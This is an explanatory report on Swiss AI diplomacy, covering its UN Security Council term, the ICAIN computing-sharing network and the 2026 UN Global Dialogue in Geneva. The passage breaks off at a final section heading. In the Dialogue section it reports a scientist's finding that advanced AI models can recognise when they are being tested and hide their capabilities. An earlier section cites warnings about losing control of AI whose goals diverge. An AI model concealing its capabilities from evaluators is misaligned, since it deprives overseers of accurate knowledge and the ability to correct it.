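# Swiss AI diplomacy: the ICAIN network, the UN Global Dialogue and the 2027 Geneva summit

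## Who makes Swiss AI diplomacy, and what Switzerland did on the UN Security Council

Swiss AI diplomacy is the Swiss government's effort to influence how states govern artificial intelligence (AI) and who benefits from it. No Swiss company builds frontier AI models, so the government works mainly through international bodies and meetings. Switzerland held an elected seat on the United Nations (UN) Security Council in 2023 and 2024 and helped found ICAIN, a network for sharing computing power, in January 2024. Geneva hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 and will host an intergovernmental AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Some people hope this work will widen access to computing power or give every state a voice, while others want few international rules and room for innovation, or binding limits on severe risks.

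### Who decides

The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, has seven members who decide collectively. One serves as president for a year, without authority over the rest. Two of their departments do most of the international work on AI. The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), under Ignazio Cassis, represents Switzerland at the UN. The department for environment, transport, energy and communications (DETEC), under Albert Rösti, includes the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), which handles digital policy.

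DETEC and the FDFA worked together on the bid for the 2027 summit, for example. Rösti had said as early as 2023 that Switzerland was interested in hosting, but the decision was up to the whole government. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz*, a discussion paper the two departments wrote in June 2025, set out the options for and against. They sent it to every other department for comment, and the Federal Council then decided in favour.

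The paper also sets out the usual Swiss case for a role in AI policy. Much of that case rests on "International Geneva", the common name for the UN bodies, other international organisations, diplomatic missions and non-governmental organisations in the city. One of them, the International Telecommunication Union, has held a yearly AI for Good summit since 2017, which the departments say draws more than 5,000 people. UVEK and EDA also pointed to Switzerland's record as a host since the UN's World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva in 2003, and to its role as depositary of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in war. They argued that neutrality makes Switzerland credible as a bridge-builder while great powers divide the world into spheres of influence.

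A country can have these assets without a frontier AI industry, which helps explain why Swiss officials cite them so often. The case is also partly defensive. The departments warned that UN headquarters was trying to move parts of digital policy, including AI governance, from Geneva to New York, that Gulf and European cities were courting international organisations, and that US policy was shrinking UN sites. A Swiss deputy state secretary told the AI for Good summit in July 2025 that the Federal Council had approved 269 million francs to stabilise and strengthen International Geneva, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025). A neutral host can bring rival governments together but has no means of making them agree.

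The 2027 summit belongs to a series that governments organise outside the UN. The series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted to draw attention to the safety risks of rapidly advancing AI. The second summit was in Seoul in May 2024. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts shifted the emphasis to using AI in the public interest, its promise for medicine, farming and climate, and France's appeal as a technology centre. New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, and Geneva will host the fifth.

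### The Council of Europe convention and Swiss law

Switzerland has no general law on AI. Its main international commitment on AI is the Framework Convention on AI, adopted in 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Thomas Schneider, deputy director of OFCOM, chaired the committee that negotiated it, according to The Swiss Times' *Council of Europe committee gives AI a legal framework*. This gave a Swiss official a central role in the talks, though a chair cannot dictate their result.

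On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the convention, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *AI regulation* (2025). It plans to limit changes to the law to specific sectors, such as health care and transport, wherever possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments are to cover much of the rest. The government thus rejected a Swiss counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Bär & Karrer's *No Swiss AI Act* (2025) noted that the convention is not self-executing, so until Swiss law changes, it does not bind companies directly and private parties cannot sue under it.

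That change is running late. The government first wanted a bill ready for public consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*. On 28 October 2026, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the consultation would take place in spring 2027. Cantons, parties and associations comment during consultation, before a bill goes to parliament. The draft is to contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. A Swiss official chaired the negotiations on the convention, and Switzerland had signed it by July 2025 but has not ratified it as of December 2026.

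### A seat on the Security Council

The Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto resolutions. The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The presidency rotates monthly among the members, who use it to put subjects of their choice on the programme. Switzerland first joined the Council in January 2023 and held the presidency in May 2023 and October 2024.

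During the term Switzerland called some meetings on technology itself and simply spoke at others:

| Date | Meeting | Who called it | Swiss part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Formal meeting on AI | United Kingdom | Speaker |
| 19 December 2023 | Informal meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation | Other members | Speaker |
| 17 May 2024 | Informal meeting on science for peace and security | Switzerland | Organiser |
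| 26 August 2024 | Sessions on science and emerging risks, during a Council visit to Geneva | Switzerland | Organiser and host |
| 21 October 2024 | Formal meeting on scientific developments | Switzerland | President |
| 19 December 2024 | Formal meeting on AI | United States | Speaker |

Other states convened all three meetings on AI as such. The Swiss initiatives concerned science in general, with AI as one field among several.

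The July 2023 meeting was the Council's first on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that governments had no agreed way to test advanced systems. Another briefer, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, suggested a Council working group on AI. The Swiss ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, opened by quoting Ameca, a humanoid robot that had spoken to a journalist at AI for Good in Geneva two weeks earlier. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Baeriswyl then called for all parties that develop or use AI, including companies, to share a common framework, starting from existing international law: "AI does not exist in a normative vacuum." She also asked that people stay at the centre, with clear responsibility for governments, firms and individuals. Finally, she asked developers and users to ensure that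 AI does not reproduce social prejudice, since a system trained on biased or unrepresentative data would give peacekeepers bad advice. Switzerland also supported prohibitions and restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

Baeriswyl also made a practical offer. The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich (ETH Zurich) was developing a prototype of an AI-assisted analysis tool for the UN Operations and Crisis Centre. It was meant to explore how AI could help peacekeeping, and above all the protection of civilians and peacekeepers, according to the ambassador's text, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). A Swiss diplomat summing up the term in December 2024 cited a different tool, which Switzerland had built with DiploFoundation, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, to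 search and analyse the data of ten Council meetings. Switzerland built it because the Council met for about 600 hours in 2023, and official records can take weeks to appear and come as long PDF files that small delegations struggle to use, according to A Plus for Peace, the Swiss government's website on its Council term. The tool is a real but modest product that made the Council easier to follow without changing what it did.

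Members already disagreed in July 2023 about whether the Council should deal with AI. Brazil warned against treating it mainly as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Baeriswyl took a middle position, that the Council should watch AI for threats to peace but follow the Assembly on the legal framework. The representative of the United Arab Emirates recalled that, five years earlier, the Emirates and Switzerland had proposed the group that became the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation.

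At the informal meeting that December, Switzerland again cited a Swiss example, the hate speech detection algorithm Bot Dog. The women's organisation Alliance F had created it with ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich. In its statement, Switzerland also insisted that measures against misinformation respect freedom of expression, including for ideas that shock (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2023).

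### The Swiss presidency of October 2024

Switzerland prepared its own meeting over several months. It held the informal session of May 2024, then three more sessions on preventing new security risks when Council members visited Geneva in August. On 21 October, Cassis chaired the formal meeting in New York, titled "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security".

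All four briefers came from institutions in Geneva or Lausanne. Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, spoke about quantum technology and artificial general intelligence (AI that could learn and apply knowledge across many fields as people do). Geiss warned that humans could lose the ability to constrain such AI and that its goals could depart from human values. The neurosurgeon Jocelyne Bloch and the neuroscientist Grégoire Courtine described implants that let paralysed patients walk again. Electrodes record activity in the brain, AI decodes the intended movement, and a second implant stimulates the spinal cord below the injury. Courtine added that their patients could steer a drone by thought alone, and that military uses for healthy people were foreseeable. Amin Awad, of the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, asked for regular updates to the Council.

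Cassis made similar requests, according to the UN Security Council's *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security* (2024). He asked the Council to draw on experts and on bodies such as the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, which Switzerland had founded in 2019, and to consider what new technology means for peace operations. He also asked that the UN Secretary-General regularly inform the Council about scientific advances, through an annual briefing or in existing reports. The United Kingdom supported using scientific analysis in Council reports, and Mozambique wanted regular briefings. Russia objected that other UN forums were already dealing with these technologies and that the Council would pre-empt them.

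The same afternoon the Council adopted a presidential statement that Switzerland had drafted, document S/PRST/2024/6. The president issues such a statement in the name of the whole Council. Members do not vote on it, but all fifteen have to accept it, so any one of them, permanent or elected, can block it. A presidential statement can record a shared position, ask the Secretary-General for reports and give diplomats something to cite later, but it cannot impose sanctions, authorise force or create new legal duties for states. Those measures require a resolution, which needs at least nine votes and no veto.

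Security Council Report's *Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments on International Peace and Security* (2024) describes the concessions Switzerland made to reach unanimity. Switzerland circulated a first draft on 4 October. Under the Council's "silence procedure" a text passes if nobody objects by a deadline, and members broke the silence three times. The first draft invited the Secretary-General to brief the Council every year and to consider scientific advances in conflict prevention and mission planning. That paragraph was removed at one member's request, though Cassis still asked for an annual briefing hours before the Council adopted the text. Early versions also affirmed that the use of scientific advances must comply with international humanitarian law and human rights law, and called for responsible and ethical use. One member had those references removed as well, which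 left only international law in general and the UN Charter. Other members secured additions on technology gaps between countries and on the work of the General Assembly.

The text that remained, the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), is ten paragraphs long and does not mention AI. In the last paragraph, members expressed a "continued commitment" to consider scientific advances "more systematically, where appropriate, and in line with its mandate". The Council adopted the statement without debate at a separate meeting, the 9754th; the video in the United Nations' *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security* (2024) lasts two minutes and fifteen seconds.

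### Did the term have influence?

The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and risks of science for peace and security* calls the statement the Council's first on the impact of scientific developments on peace and security. That is defensible for this exact subject, but the Council had already issued a presidential statement on new technology in peacekeeping in May 2021, and China had organised an informal meeting on emerging technologies the same month.

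The Council discussed AI again on 19 December 2024, at a meeting chaired by US Secretary of State Antony Blinken. Speaking for Switzerland, Thomas Gürber urged the Council to encourage an inclusive discussion of AI governance, to use AI in carrying out its own mandates, and to promote safety measures over the whole life of an AI system, according to the full text in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2024). He noted that states that lead in AI sit on the Council and bear a particular responsibility. He also cited the October statement as proof of the Council's "determination" to take science into account more systematically, a description that is stronger than the agreed wording and leaves out "where appropriate". Russia had joined the consensus in October, but its ambassador still maintained at the December meeting that the Council was not the right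 platform for AI, according to the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence* (2024).

Switzerland continued to cite the statement after leaving the Council, including in September 2025, when it took part in a further Council debate on AI led by South Korea (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2025). It is hard to credit Switzerland with that debate, however, because South Korea had its own reasons to keep AI under discussion. It had hosted the AI summit of May 2024, and its work with the Netherlands had led to two conferences on military AI. Switzerland got fifteen divided governments to agree that science belongs in the Council's work, but it failed to secure any procedure for including it.

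That same autumn, the Netherlands and South Korea took a resolution on military AI to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General and affirmed that humanitarian law and human rights law apply to AI in the military domain. It passed by 165 votes to two, with six abstentions, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Russia voted against it but could not block it, whereas in the Security Council one member's objection had been enough to remove similar wording from the Swiss draft.

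## Sharing computing power through ICAIN

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which Switzerland helped found while it sat on the UN Security Council, gives researchers time on supercomputers. It reflects the view that unequal access to computing power, data and skills is the first problem AI diplomacy should solve. On this view, a country whose scientists cannot build or test AI systems will depend on what others choose to build, whatever rules states agree on.

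### The founders' argument

Modern AI systems learn from large amounts of data, which takes many specialised chips. ETH Zurich (2024) argued in its press release for the launch that many institutions, especially in the Southern Hemisphere, have no access to the technology because key components are costly and scarce. Alexandre Fasel, state secretary at the FDFA, noted in the same release that private companies held most of the capacity to develop generative AI, which produces text or images. He feared that they would mainly develop products that make money quickly but are too expensive for people in low-income countries. The capacity was also concentrated in a few regions, so developers mostly ignored the languages and cultures of disadvantaged groups when training their models.

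Fasel expected the digital divide to widen if nothing changed. "Thanks to ICAIN, we are closing this gap," he said in FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024). There is some evidence that the divide is widening. According to Microsoft research cited by Asia Society, AI adoption has grown almost twice as fast in the Global North (the richer countries) as in the Global South, though this measures the use of AI and not the ability to develop it. In their summit paper of June 2025, UVEK and EDA argued that unequal computing capacity, access to data and know-how could also increase global imbalances of power.

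Ciira wa Maina is a professor at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Nyeri, Kenya, and chairs the board of Data Science Africa, a non-profit that trains young scientists. He told Russo (2026) that his laboratory has talented engineers and good local data, but that access to computing "has been a constant issue". Russo's article describes ICAIN's work in detail, though its publisher, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), is one of ICAIN's founders.

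### The founders and their machines

ICAIN grew out of the Swiss Call for Trust & Transparency in AI, according to *Katharina Frey*, RegHorizon's profile of the Swiss diplomat who led the network's early work. Through the Call, the FDFA and ETH Zurich brought companies, researchers and diplomats together. The founders launched ICAIN in Davos on 17 January 2024, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. The programme, Cyber Valley's *Launch of an international computation and AI network of excellence initiative* (2024), allotted twenty minutes to the launch and listed Fasel, Maina and three scientists from Swiss and German institutions as speakers.

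| Founder | What it brings |
|---|---|
| FDFA | Leadership of the initiative, through its Digitalisation Division |
| ETH Zurich | AI researchers and the post of executive director |
| EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne | AI researchers |
| CSCS | Time on its supercomputers and help from its engineers |
| ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers | Scientific advice on how to use the computing time |
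| Data Science Africa | A network of African data scientists, training and the leader of the first pilot |
| CSC, Finland's IT centre for science | Time on the supercomputer LUMI |

ELLIS's contribution draws on more than 1,000 scientists, according to its *Rebalancing the global AI landscape* (2024). Data Science Africa is ICAIN's only founder from outside Europe.

CSCS first gave ICAIN access to the Piz Daint supercomputer and then to its successor, Alps, in Lugano. Alps has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, which are designed for AI and scientific computing, according to an unsigned blog post, *Swiss AI Initiative* (2026). ICAIN's researchers share the machine with many others. According to ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, the Swiss national weather service runs its forecasts on Alps and groups from ETH Zurich use it for climate research.

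LUMI is in Kajaani, Finland. According to Axner in *LUMI*, CSC hosts it for ten European countries, including Switzerland, which joined before ICAIN existed. It belongs to the "pre-exascale" class, just below machines that make a billion billion calculations per second. In LUMI's *World's most powerful supercomputers support UN SDGs and global sustainability*, CSC's managing director, Kimmo Koski, said that LUMI had already proved itself in developing large language models such as Poro 34B and OLMo. Russo describes work on Alps but no ICAIN project on LUMI.

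### How a project gets onto a supercomputer

The founders called their approach "bottom-up", because researchers propose the projects. For a scientist without a supercomputer, the process has four steps:

1. The scientist applies with a project that serves the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and asks only for resources that are otherwise out of reach.
2. ICAIN selects projects. The FDFA said in February 2024 that the network would settle its selection criteria that year, but neither the founders' announcements nor Russo's article sets out criteria or names the people who decide.
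3. A supercomputing centre provides machine time. At CSCS, engineers also help the team get started with large-scale computing, and Swissinfo reports that each project can call on leading academic AI experts.
4. The team makes its results public and is open about both the AI model and the data used to train it.

The supercomputing centres contribute the machine time in kind. The founders also hoped that companies, foundations, research institutes and international organisations would give money, computing power or expertise. Russo writes that ICAIN "funds" projects but gives no amounts, so it is unclear who pays for salaries, travel or data collection.

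### What has happened since the launch

The founders planned to draft governance rules, secure funding and begin the first pilots in 2024, and to have all the organisational structures in place by 2025. The pilots began in 2024, but setting up the organisation took longer. In October of that year ICAIN was still establishing its framework and looking for partners, according to Innovation Park Zurich's *International Computational and AI Network Meeting* (2024). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, still called Frey the "future" executive director. She had taken up the post by February 2026, and the World Economic Forum's *Katharina Frey* places the post at ETH Zurich. *The International Computation and AI Network*, a page by CSC, one of the founders, still presents full operation "by early 2025" as a plan.

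None of these accounts mentions a separate legal form, budget, staff count or total of computing hours for ICAIN. They also mention no open call for projects, although the approach depends on applications. A researcher in Ghana or Bolivia could not learn from them when to apply or on what terms.

The number of pilots is better documented, though early counts differ. In February 2024 the FDFA wrote of three with Data Science Africa, while Swissinfo later counted two science projects in Africa and one with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). By February 2026 there were five, according to Russo:

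- Maina leads a project on weather forecasts for African farming.
- ETH Zurich, EPFL and the ICRC are developing language models for humanitarian work.
- A third team combines AI with spectroscopy, which analyses the light a plant reflects or absorbs, to detect plant diseases early. CSC describes the planned tools as smartphone-based.
- The fourth project teaches AI skills in farming communities in Eastern Africa.
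- The fifth, "The AI Driving License", is an open-source educational game.

Russo reports results only for the first. ICAIN has also found a partner in Asia. According to ITU, AI Singapore, a national research programme, was to use the Swiss-made language model to develop AI for Southeast Asia. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS built that model, Apertus. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that one version of SEA-LION, AI Singapore's own model family, now builds on Apertus. This may be a result of the partnership, but Apertus is open for anyone to use, so AI Singapore could have done the same without ICAIN.

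### The African weather pilot

About 95 percent of agriculture in sub-Saharan Africa depends on rain, and farmers need forecasts to decide when to plant, irrigate and harvest. Maina's team set out to test how well GraphCast, a leading AI weather model made by Google DeepMind, works there. Conventional forecasts use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will develop, whereas GraphCast learned how weather develops from ERA5, an archive that reconstructs several decades of global weather.

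The team ran GraphCast on Alps, using a data pipeline it had built to prepare weather data for the model and process its forecasts. It then compared the forecasts with measurements from more than 100 weather stations across Africa. Errors in the rainfall and temperature forecasts were about twice as large as is typical in Europe. Maina and two colleagues described the pipeline in a paper for the 2025 IST-Africa conference in Nairobi.

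According to Maina, the errors arise because ERA5 does not always capture local weather patterns in Africa. The remedy would be to fine-tune the model, or train it further on regional data, which again requires a supercomputer. In February 2026, Maina still hoped to do this next. The explanation is plausible, but researchers would need to fine-tune the model to find out whether African data reduces the errors. So far the pilot has measured forecast errors that matter to millions of farmers, but it has not given them a better forecast.

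How much of this work needs a supercomputer is also debatable. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026) argues that AI can provide forecasts for Africa at radically lower cost, on infrastructure that any government or humanitarian organisation can use. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. However, the paper supports its accuracy claims with general comparisons, such as GraphCast outperforming a leading European physics-based model on 99.7 percent of variables in the lower atmosphere. Maina's station data suggest that such scores can hide poor forecasts in Africa. Cheap machines may therefore be enough for daily forecasts, but fine-tuning still needs a supercomputer like Alps.

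The models have since improved. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), which also concerns Africa, evaluates GraphCast alongside two newer AI models, GenCast and FGN. Maina's team would have to repeat its comparison using the newer models to know whether the gap with Europe persists.

### Can donated computing time narrow the gap?

Critics can first object that ICAIN is small. UVEK and EDA recorded that governments at the Paris summit outbid each other with promises of hundreds of billions in AI investment. ICAIN looks small even among public projects. Current AI, founded at that summit, is mobilising 2.5 billion dollars over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. The Swiss AI Initiative, the national programme behind Apertus, has 20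 million francs and more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour). Using 10 million GPU hours would occupy a machine with 10,000 such chips for about six weeks. Without a figure for ICAIN, nobody outside the network can compare what Switzerland gives foreign researchers with what it gives its own.

Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, makes a more modest case than Fasel did. He told Russo that capable partners can "drive the science independently" once they have the right infrastructure, and that better weather data and models are in everyone's interest. Similarly, three of ICAIN's founders did not intend Apertus to compete with the budgets of leading AI firms, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces a open language model*. This modest case is more convincing because a few projects on shared machines cannot close a gap between continents,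 but they can let a particular team do work it could not do before. Maina's team, for example, had never used a machine of this size.

Computing power may not always be what is missing, though. Jovan Kurbalija, the director of DiploFoundation, argues that most humanitarian tasks need well-structured knowledge from experience more than massive infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building trustworthy AI for humanitarian response*. ICAIN's humanitarian pilot partly supports his view. Its main difficulties are that data from conflicts is sensitive and that training data underrepresents the Global South, and more chips would solve neither problem. Maina's laboratory already had skilled people and local data, yet he recalled a steep learning curve and especially valued the help of the CSCS engineers.

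A team keeps such skills and its published results after a project ends, but it loses access to the machine. Asia Society reports that Asian countries want computing power without becoming more dependent on foreign providers, and the same concern applies to ICAIN, whose two supercomputers are both in Europe. ICAIN's founders say they want researchers, international organisations and governments to build and run AI "on their own terms". To do so, teams that need to retrain models regularly would need either long-term guarantees of access or machines nearer home, and the founders have announced neither.

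African partners have some influence. Data Science Africa is a founder and leads the weather pilot, and Data Science Africa (2024) presented the network as a chance to share its members' expertise as well as to receive help. For Maina, equity also depends on which problems scientists study, and he expects his team's novel questions to benefit the Global North too. Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice-president for research, likewise argued that farmers elsewhere could use solutions developed in Africa. But without published rules, it is impossible to tell whether Data Science Africa also has a say over the budget or the choice of projects. One discouraging sign is that the announcement of ICAIN's session at the New Delhi summit, FDFA's *Swiss session at the AI Impact Summit* (2026), promised "leading voices from Africa, Europe, and Asia" but listed no speaker from an African institution.

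Other organisations are trying to have Africans do more of the work. Oxfam plans a language model for aid organisations that teams in the Global South will develop and run. It hopes to host the model in Kenya but expects problems with infrastructure, according to Future of Good's *Custom LLMs and collaborative datasets*. In February 2026, India, Italy and Kenya announced a partnership to move AI in Africa beyond isolated pilot projects, according to BABL AI's *India, Italy and Kenya Launch Trilateral Partnership to Expand Sovereign AI* (2026). These are also still plans, and ICAIN has the advantage that it has already given an African team access to a supercomputer.

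Switzerland has kept sharing computing power on its agenda for the 2027 summit. At an official preparatory event in Bengaluru in early December 2026, Indian and Swiss participants named access to computing infrastructure, data sharing and AI for science as possible areas of cooperation. IANS's report on the event, *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026), does not mention ICAIN.

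## Giving every state a voice through the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva

Many governments expect AI to change their societies while a few countries and companies decide how it works. Access to a supercomputer does not give these governments a say in the rules for AI, which they consider legitimate only if every state can help make them. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is the UN's main attempt to include every state.

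### The case for a universal forum

AI rules already exist in national laws, technical standards and agreements between small groups of states. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of these rules, while the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say.

Several ministers in Geneva argued for giving every state a voice in AI governance, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Kenya's minister warned that countries in the Global South could remain consumers of technology they did not shape while bearing harms they did not create. Costa Rica's minister noted that Latin America and the Caribbean have more than 660 million people but attract 1 percent of global investment in AI. She wanted the region to be able to assess risks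 and influence standards, which access to imported systems does not allow. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the largest group of developing countries at the UN. Its representative argued that AI governance cannot succeed if only those with great technological capabilities shape it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that if countries do not agree on how to test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one. Governments also have more reason to enforce a safety standard they helped to write.

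### What the Dialogue may do

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. The same month, member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote.

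The resolution, UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), makes the Dialogue a platform where governments and others discuss cooperation and share experience. It lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in capacity, including high-performance computing
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
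- compatibility between different countries' approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The Dialogue excludes military AI and has no power to adopt rules or create duties for states or companies. The only document required from the first session is a summary by its co-chairs, which states do not negotiate. The co-chairs of the second session have the harder task of consulting governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

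The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the same resolution created, supplies the evidence for the Dialogue. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. Their annual report to the Dialogue must be "non-prescriptive", so governments decide what to do about the findings.

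The Assembly decided that the Dialogue would meet every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside existing UN meetings. The next session takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue would return to Geneva in 2028, but only if the Assembly extends it. The Assembly may decide on that when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

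### Who ran the session and what Switzerland paid

Swiss officials often present the Dialogue as part of Geneva's role in AI policy, but Switzerland neither convened nor chaired it:

| Who | Role in the 2026 Dialogue |
|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Created the Dialogue and set its subjects, length and location |
| El Salvador and Estonia | Co-chaired it, chose the main topics and wrote the summary |
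| ITU and UNESCO | Coordinated the secretariat, with two UN offices |
| Switzerland | Was the host country and one of many speakers |

A host country admits the delegates, helps protect them and supports the organisations that run the meeting. The session took place at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. ITU's secretary-general thanked Switzerland there for its "very generous support" but did not give a figure.

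The 269 million francs approved in 2025 are for International Geneva as a whole, so they do not show what the Dialogue cost. According to Digital Watch, the Swiss official who presented the package said the multilateral system was under political and financial strain. He wanted organisations to develop and launch practical technology in Geneva as well as set norms there.

Attending also costs money. The General Assembly told the UN to run the Dialogue within existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to pay for travel from developing countries. Rösti did not mention a Swiss contribution to this travel in either of his speeches that week.

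### Two days in July 2026

Reports of attendance differ. The UN's figure is 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that there were more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives only 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The highest figures probably reflect registrations, since a UN official told the opening session that more than 4,000 people had registered. All 193 member states were invited, but on the UN's figure about 30 sent no delegation.

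The states that came had little time to speak. National speakers had three minutes, while heads of state and speakers for groups had five. The organisers switched off the microphone when time ran out, cutting off the foreign minister of the Republic of Congo in mid-sentence. States could also submit written statements.

The programme had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. More than 1,500 written submissions had arrived beforehand. ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum where governments set the priorities may therefore reach different conclusions from one where scientists, companies and campaigners have equal weight.

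The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report on the first morning. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said there is still no technical guarantee that AI will follow human instructions, norms or laws. Tests had also shown that advanced models can recognise when they are being tested and hide what they can do. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, described the report as the minimum that all 40 members agreed on. In one of her examples, machine translation involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such an error could kill people who had no part in designing the system.

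The report also measured how concentrated AI development is. It found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, as cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). These figures gave developing countries independent support for a complaint they had made for years, although equal speaking time does not change the distribution of computing power.

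In their summary, the co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
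- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These points are broad enough for most governments to accept, and they come without deadlines, targets or money.

### Rösti's speech for the Freedom Online Coalition

Rösti spoke on the first day for Switzerland and for the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries that promotes internet freedom and that Switzerland chaired in 2026. He asked for truly multi-stakeholder processes, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. He also wanted AI governance firmly based on human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. He said the UN should "set an example" in its own practices, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

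The coalition had adopted a more detailed joint statement the week before. Its members called for human rights impact assessments, meaningful human oversight, independent scrutiny of AI systems and remedies for people harmed by AI, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*.

Giving every state a voice can conflict with giving people outside government a voice. Zambia, speaking for a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building, stressed each country's right to choose its own path and protect its technological sovereignty. CSIS found a similar division in 2025, when many developing countries emphasised sovereignty and many Western states preferred a process led by independent experts. Resolution 79/325 only partly meets the coalition's demand. Other participants may join the discussions and send contributions, but the consultations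 on "common understandings" are between governments.

### How open was it?

To include participants from outside government, the organisers planned for each thematic session to have one co-chair from a member state and one from another group, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. But participants at a follow-up meeting in Geneva wanted to know more about how the agenda came about and asked for more than symbolic inclusion, the Global Network Initiative reports. FDFA officials told the same meeting that wider participation must be built in from the start.

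CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a report in which several civil society coalitions made requests for the next session. They wanted speakers confirmed at least two weeks ahead, a way for those who cannot take the floor to contribute, and help with visas. They also asked the co-chairs to include "red lines" in the summary, such as bans on social scoring and biometric mass surveillance, but the four areas of convergence contain no such bans.

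Richardson (2026) reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that African representatives said high visa refusal rates keep African experts out of global meetings. Richardson does not say which countries refused the visas. However, Swiss authorities decide on visas for meetings in Geneva, so Switzerland can affect who attends even though it does not control the agenda.

Some groups were barely present. Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth-led non-profit, asked everyone aged 30 or under to stand and counted perhaps 10 or 15 people. A speaker from the Global Cities Hub, which connects local governments with international organisations, complained that cities had no part in the discussion although they use much of this technology.

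### Is another forum worthwhile without binding results?

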